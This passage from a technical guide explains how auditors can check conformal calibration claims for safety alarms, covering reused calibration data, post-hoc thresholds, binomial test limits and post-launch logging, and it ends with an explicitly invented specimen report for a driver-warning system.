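A score trained on the calibration examples will usually rate them as more dangerous than equally dangerous new cases. The threshold is then too low, even though the miss rate on the calibration set matches the target.

The auditor can look for this by comparing old and new unsafe scores. Suppose a team calibrated on 59 unsafe examples and later collected 20 more, and four of the new scores are higher than all the old ones. The four highest of the 79 scores are then all new. If the cases were exchangeable, the chance of that would be

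$$\frac{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17}{79 \times 78 \times 77 \times 76} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Either the score has learned from the calibration examples or conditions have changed.

Reusing calibration data doesn't always show in the test figures. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) reports a simulation in which a three-stage selection process gave nearly identical results whether the stages shared one calibration set or each had fresh data. Good test figures are therefore not evidence that the team kept its data apart, and an auditor should ask for the list of recordings used at each step.

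The robot failure detector *Foresight* shows why the list has to include every trained component. Its final classifier was not trained on the calibration runs, but the world model that supplies the classifier's inputs was. The world model may predict those runs better than new ones, so new successful runs could look more suspicious and cause extra false alarms. The same calibration runs also set the centre, spread and width of the band, so no step used calibration runs that the other steps had not already used.

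### Levels and thresholds chosen after the results

*Foresight* tried 15 limits on false alarms, from 2% to 90%. For each method and benchmark, it chose the limit with the best balanced accuracy over three rounds of cross-validation. It says it fixed this choice before reporting test results, but it doesn't make clear whether these accuracies came from validation data or from the test runs. If they came from the test runs, the reported accuracy is the best of 15 attempts and probably somewhat too high. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the chosen limit, so its comparison of methods doesn't rest on the accuracy figures alone.

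The chosen limits can also be checked against the number of runs. For two of the three simulated benchmarks, the best version of the detector used a limit of 2%, which takes at least 49 successful calibration runs. The paper's counts and splits imply far fewer:

| Benchmark | All runs | Calibration runs per round | Successful ones among them | Lowest limit they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 500 | About 42 | About 25 | 3.8% |
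| ManiSkill-Long | 319 | About 27 | About 10 | 9% |

The 2% is therefore best read as a tuning setting.

A team can also repeat the calibration and keep the result it likes best. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how much this raises the miss rate. Suppose a team calibrates five times, each time on 99 new unsafe examples, and deploys the lowest of the five thresholds because it gives the fewest false alarms. By this formula, the average miss rate rises from 5% to between 7% and 8%. An auditor can't detect this by inspecting the deployed threshold, because a single calibration could have produced the same one. The auditor has to ask how many calibrations the team ran, and ideally see a plan written before the first.

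### What a fresh test can establish

The best check is to freeze the score and the threshold, then test them on new unsafe cases. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, explains that for a fixed rule, each new case is an independent trial with the same chance of a miss, so the binomial distribution gives exact limits. If the same cases also set the threshold, the rule depends on them and the calculation no longer applies. The calculation is also valid only for a quantity the team chose in advance, not for the best result from a sweep.

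Suppose the rule misses none of 20 new unsafe cases. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate $r$ at which a record this good would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 13.9\%.$$

The perfect record is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of almost 14%. If the rule misses one of the 20, the auditor adds the probability of exactly one miss:

$$(1-r)^{20} + 20\,r\,(1-r)^{19} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 21.6\%.$$

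| New unsafe cases | Limit with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no misses in 20, its upper limit on the miss rate is 16.8%, so the auditor should check whether a report uses a one-sided or two-sided interval.

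A test that fails to establish a miss rate below 5% doesn't show that the rule is bad. With 60 unsafe cases, the test establishes this only if the rule catches all of them, and a rule that truly misses 2% of unsafe situations will do so in only 30% of such tests.

Whether test results refute a claim also depends on the kind of guarantee. If a fixed rule misses exactly 5% of unsafe situations, the chance of four or more misses in 20 is 1.6%, so that result would be strong evidence against a claim that the deployed threshold misses at most 5%. But if the team promised only an average of 5% and set its threshold at the highest of 19 unsafe scores, the same result has a 5.9% chance, because some calibration sets produce a poor threshold. The result doesn't break that promise, but the threshold still needs replacing.

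Once a team adjusts the threshold in response to a test, the test cases have become calibration data. The next claim needs new ones.

### What to log after launch

Because drivers react to alerts, the log has to keep enough detail to estimate later what would have happened without the alerts. For each drive, it should contain the sensor recordings, every score, the software version and threshold, the time of any alert, what the driver did next, and the smallest gap that followed. The log also has to include drives without an alert, since all the misses are among them.

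An alert followed by braking and a safe outcome should count as "unknown", not as a catch or a false alarm. Suppose a year's log contains 12 unsafe situations without an alert, 8 with one, and 400 unknowns. The miss rate is 12 in 420, or 2.9%, if every unknown would have become unsafe without the braking, and 12 in 20, or 60%, if none would have.

To narrow this range, reviewers can take a random 100 of the unknowns and estimate from the recordings what would have happened if the driver hadn't reacted. If they judge 55 of the 100 unsafe, then about 220 of the 400 would be unsafe, and the estimated miss rate is 12 in 240, or 5%. With the sampling error from reviewing only 100, the range is about 4% to 6%. This doesn't account for chance in the 12 misses or for mistakes by the reviewers.

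Before launch, the team should write down what will make it recalibrate. A change to the sensors, the simulator or the safety limit is always a reason, and so is a test result that would be very unlikely if the claim were true. A sudden change in the number of alerts is a reason to collect new labels quickly, but not by itself a reason to recalibrate.

The team can't simply add unsafe cases from the log to the old calibration set. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) explains the problem for active learning, where earlier results influence which cases get labeled, so the enlarged set no longer supports the usual guarantee. Alerts bias an alarm's log in a similar way. A random sample of drives, with reviewers' estimates for the unknowns, avoids most of this bias. The team should hold back part of that sample for the next test.

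### A specimen report

All details of this driver-warning system are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the deployed threshold misses at most 5% of unsafe journeys. A journey is unsafe if, with no alert given, the gap to another car falls below two metres at more than 50 km/h. An alert less than 1.5 seconds before that moment counts as a miss. |
| Data | One journey drawn at random from each of 46,000 cars, recorded with alerts switched off. Of these, 184 (0.4%) were unsafe. A random 124 of them set the threshold, and the other 60 were kept for the test. The forecasting software trained on other cars. |
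| Labels | Gap measured by radar. Two people checked all 184 unsafe journeys and 500 random safe ones. |
| Threshold | Forecast clearance of 7.4 metres, the third-highest score among the 124. Each score is the lowest forecast between 10 and 1.5 seconds before the gap fell below two metres. The team chose the rank before seeing the scores and calibrated once. |
| Test of misses | One miss in 60 unsafe journeys (1.7%). The exact upper limit at 95% confidence is 7.7%, so the test agrees with the claim but doesn't establish it alone. |
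| Test of false alarms | At least one alert in 150 of 3,000 safe journeys (5.0%, and at most 5.7% with 95% confidence). At the recorded base rate, about one journey with an alert in 14 is unsafe. |
| Limits | No recordings on snow and none with trailers. The 5% applies to all unsafe journeys together, and the miss rate for motorcycles alone may be higher. |
| Recalibration | After any change to the radar, the forecasting software or the two-metre limit, and otherwise after a yearly test on at least 60 new unsafe journeys if four or more of them are misses per 20 tested. |
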